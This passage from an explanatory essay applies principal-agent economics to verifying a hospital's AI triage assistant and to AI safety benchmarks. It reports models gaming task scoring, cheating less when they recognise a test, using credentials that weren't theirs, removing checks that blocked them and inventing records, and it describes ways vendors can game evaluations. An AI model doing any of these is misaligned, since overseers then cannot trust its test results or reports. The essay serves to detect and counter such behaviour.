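Together, the two firms also lose twice what the failure costs, so both gain from hiding it. This is a problem at the hospital because the clinicians who look for misses work for one of the firms that would pay. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study parties who work in sequence, can collude and know things the customer doesn't. When their liability is limited, the customer has to consider how they divide the gains.

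The vendor's liability at the hospital is capped at £150,000 a year, while the hospital values avoiding one case of lasting harm at £500,000. If charged for the full loss, both firms would pay for bad luck as well as for poor work. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the group penalty doesn't generally produce the best effort when the parties dislike risk. Of the schemes it examines that need no outsider, the one that works under the widest range of conditions punishes every member but one when the result is poor, and few hospitals would sign a contract on those terms.

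This assumes that everyone can see only the total. The hospital avoids most of the problem by keeping logs that show whether the software lost a message, the model and backstop overlooked it, or a nurse opened it late. The vendor and the hospital can then each answer for their own misses, but the model's developer still bears almost none of the loss.

### Paying for one task out of several

Dividing the target creates a different problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to concentrate on the basic skills being tested. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

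In the central version of their model, an agent divides its time between tasks, and its costs depend only on the total time. An hour therefore costs the same whichever task it goes to, and the agent spends it where the reward is higher. If the first task pays α₁ per unit and the second pays α₂, both get attention only when the two are equal. But rewarding a task that is hard to measure is expensive, because the agent's income then varies with the measurement error. The cost of that risk is

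½ × r × α² × σ²

where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. If σ² is very large for the second task, α₂ has to be close to zero, and any substantial α₁ will pull the agent away from that task. The customer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when it can measure the first task perfectly. (This works only if the agent does a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus.)

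At the hospital, the vendor can most easily reduce the number of urgent messages the assistant overlooks by making it flag more messages. An assistant that sends every message to a nurse never overlooks an urgent one, but it does no sorting. Nurses would then open many messages late, which would breach the overall limit. But late opening counts against the hospital's share, so the vendor would still have fully kept its own promise.

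The vendor therefore needs a second limit, on false alarms. If nurses can spare 100 hours a month for alerts and each alert takes a minute, they can review 6,000 a month. About 1,000 of those are urgent, which leaves room for 5,000 false alarms, or roughly 10% of the 49,000 routine messages. The table shows four settings of an invented assistant.

| Setting | Urgent messages overlooked a year | Routine messages flagged | Nurses' time a month |
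|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0 | 100% | 833 hours |
| Cautious | 2 | 30% | 262 hours |
| Balanced | 6 | 9% | 90 hours |
| Sparing | 40 | 2% | 33 hours |

Only the balanced setting meets both limits. If no setting did, the assistant wouldn't be good enough. Basu and colleagues reached that conclusion about every set-up they tried, using their own pair of limits. Testing the second limit adds very little work, since clinicians already have to read about 294,000 routine messages to find the 5,990 urgent ones.

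Two limits still leave out whatever nobody measures, such as the tone of the automatic replies. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The hospital could pay the vendor by results to sort messages and have its own salaried staff write the replies.

### Better scores without better safety

A vendor can also improve its score on the measured task without making anyone safer by training the assistant on the test messages themselves, which mostly teaches it the answers. Training on messages like those in the test is legitimate, and it helps patients if live messages are similar. The verifier can detect training on the test messages by adding fresh messages from the same source. If the assistant misses none of 5,990 old messages and 8 of 5,990 fresh ones, luck is a poor explanation, because all eight misses would fall among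 the fresh messages by chance only once in 256 times.

A vendor can also choose favourable conditions. Under the contract, messages outside the assistant's scope go straight to staff, so the vendor could set the assistant to label every confusing message out of scope. If the assistant handed back 5% of all messages, staff would have 2,500 extra to sort each month, and the vendor's figures would improve. Routine messages that the assistant wrongly hands back should therefore count as false alarms. The developer of a general-purpose model can choose conditions more freely, since it can give the model more computing time in the test than customers will pay for.

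AI models also exploit flaws in a task's scoring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models did so slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

#### Safetywashing

Developers can also present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for this practice and tests which safety benchmarks allow it. It first gives each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 general ability tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the test scores. The paper then measures how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matches their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For every benchmark,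 a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
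| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

A developer that trained a larger model could expect the first four scores to rise without any work on safety. The two halves of BBQ, the ambiguous questions and the clear ones, gave opposite results, although both are nominally about bias. The clear questions were included only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result.

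One objection is that a gain in safety is worth having wherever it comes from. If a model overlooks fewer strokes because it knows more medicine, the hospital's patients are safer, and the hospital needn't care that the cause was general ability. The correlation matters more to someone judging whether a developer's safety research achieved anything that a larger model wouldn't have. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The models they used are now old, so the figures could differ for current ones.

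### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a poor guide to live use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends distinguishing whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so and whether it acts on it, which makes the evidence easier to follow.

Recent models are good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presented 746 records of conversations and tasks to 12 models, with 413 from tests and the rest from real use. It measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026) reports in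 *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

How often a model mentions being tested is a much less reliable sign of how often it recognises tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the newer model mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and tries three kinds of method for detecting recognition from a model's internal activity instead. The researchers checked the results using a model built to reveal when it had recognised a test, and found none of the methods reliable.

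Testing can change a model's behaviour for better or worse. In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), although people usually worry that models behave better in tests. The models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of cases in real work.

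The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and the wrong guesses may have been more common in harder cases. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar result for a different model, whose compliance with a request depended on whether it took the test to be about ability or safety.

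People often fear that a model will behave better when it can tell it is being measured, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this effect in Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task and tested only one added line, picked as the most telling of the changes from earlier trials. peralice calls the results very tentative.

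In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, internal readings linked recognition of the test to an actual choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a customer can't correct the test results for this effect.

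For the hospital's assistant, the risk is probably small, because the test uses real messages and the same software. Details such as last year's dates could still reveal that it is a test. The verifier can change the dates, or add urgent messages from fictitious patients to the live ones. At three a day, there would be 1,095 in a year. If nurses opened all of them in time, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate would be about 1 in 365. That isn't low enough to prove that the assistant meets the limit, but this check could show whether the original test was badly wrong.

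### Making a target harder to game

A model may still recognise secret test cases as tests, even though the vendor can't train on them. The cases also need replacing, because a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to OpenAI's account in Infobae. The new cases should differ in kind from the old ones, as Fable 5.2's results show. It hardly ever cheated on most of the tasks in peralice's benchmark of tempting shortcuts, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task from another benchmark about as readily as an earlier model did. One task isn't much evidence, but it suggests that a model can learn to avoid the traps it recognises without becoming more honest.

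Using several measures makes it harder to improve one at the expense of another. The hospital's two limits make this harder for false alarms, and Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. Li and colleagues would add a score for how easily models recognise the test. That score needs care too, because the choice of questions can shift it by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of their 12 models.

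OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with AI agents that search for failures. These agents found models using credentials that weren't theirs, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records without telling the user. Such searches can reveal failures that no fixed test covers, but they can't supply the failure rate for a contract because the agents deliberately look for the worst cases.

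Independent testers are useful partly because they can refuse to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A developer with a release date has less reason to conclude that its own test results are unreliable.

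An outside estimate can also help critics challenge a doubtful decision. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi used METR's estimate to dispute this decision, although the estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability. The estimate didn't change Anthropic's decision.

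Outside testers often lack the access they need. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Making that adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which a verifier for the hospital would have to get from the developer.

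The most direct check is to compare test results with what happens in use. Hsu and Arnesen found their gap of 10 to 37 points this way, and they could not have measured it by studying the test alone. The hospital can do the same with its incident reports. If the assistant overlooks 1 urgent message in 2,000, as its share of the limit allows, the hospital should expect one missed message every two months. At that rate, four in the first month would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the hospital should stop relying on the test and find out how those four messages differed from those in the test.
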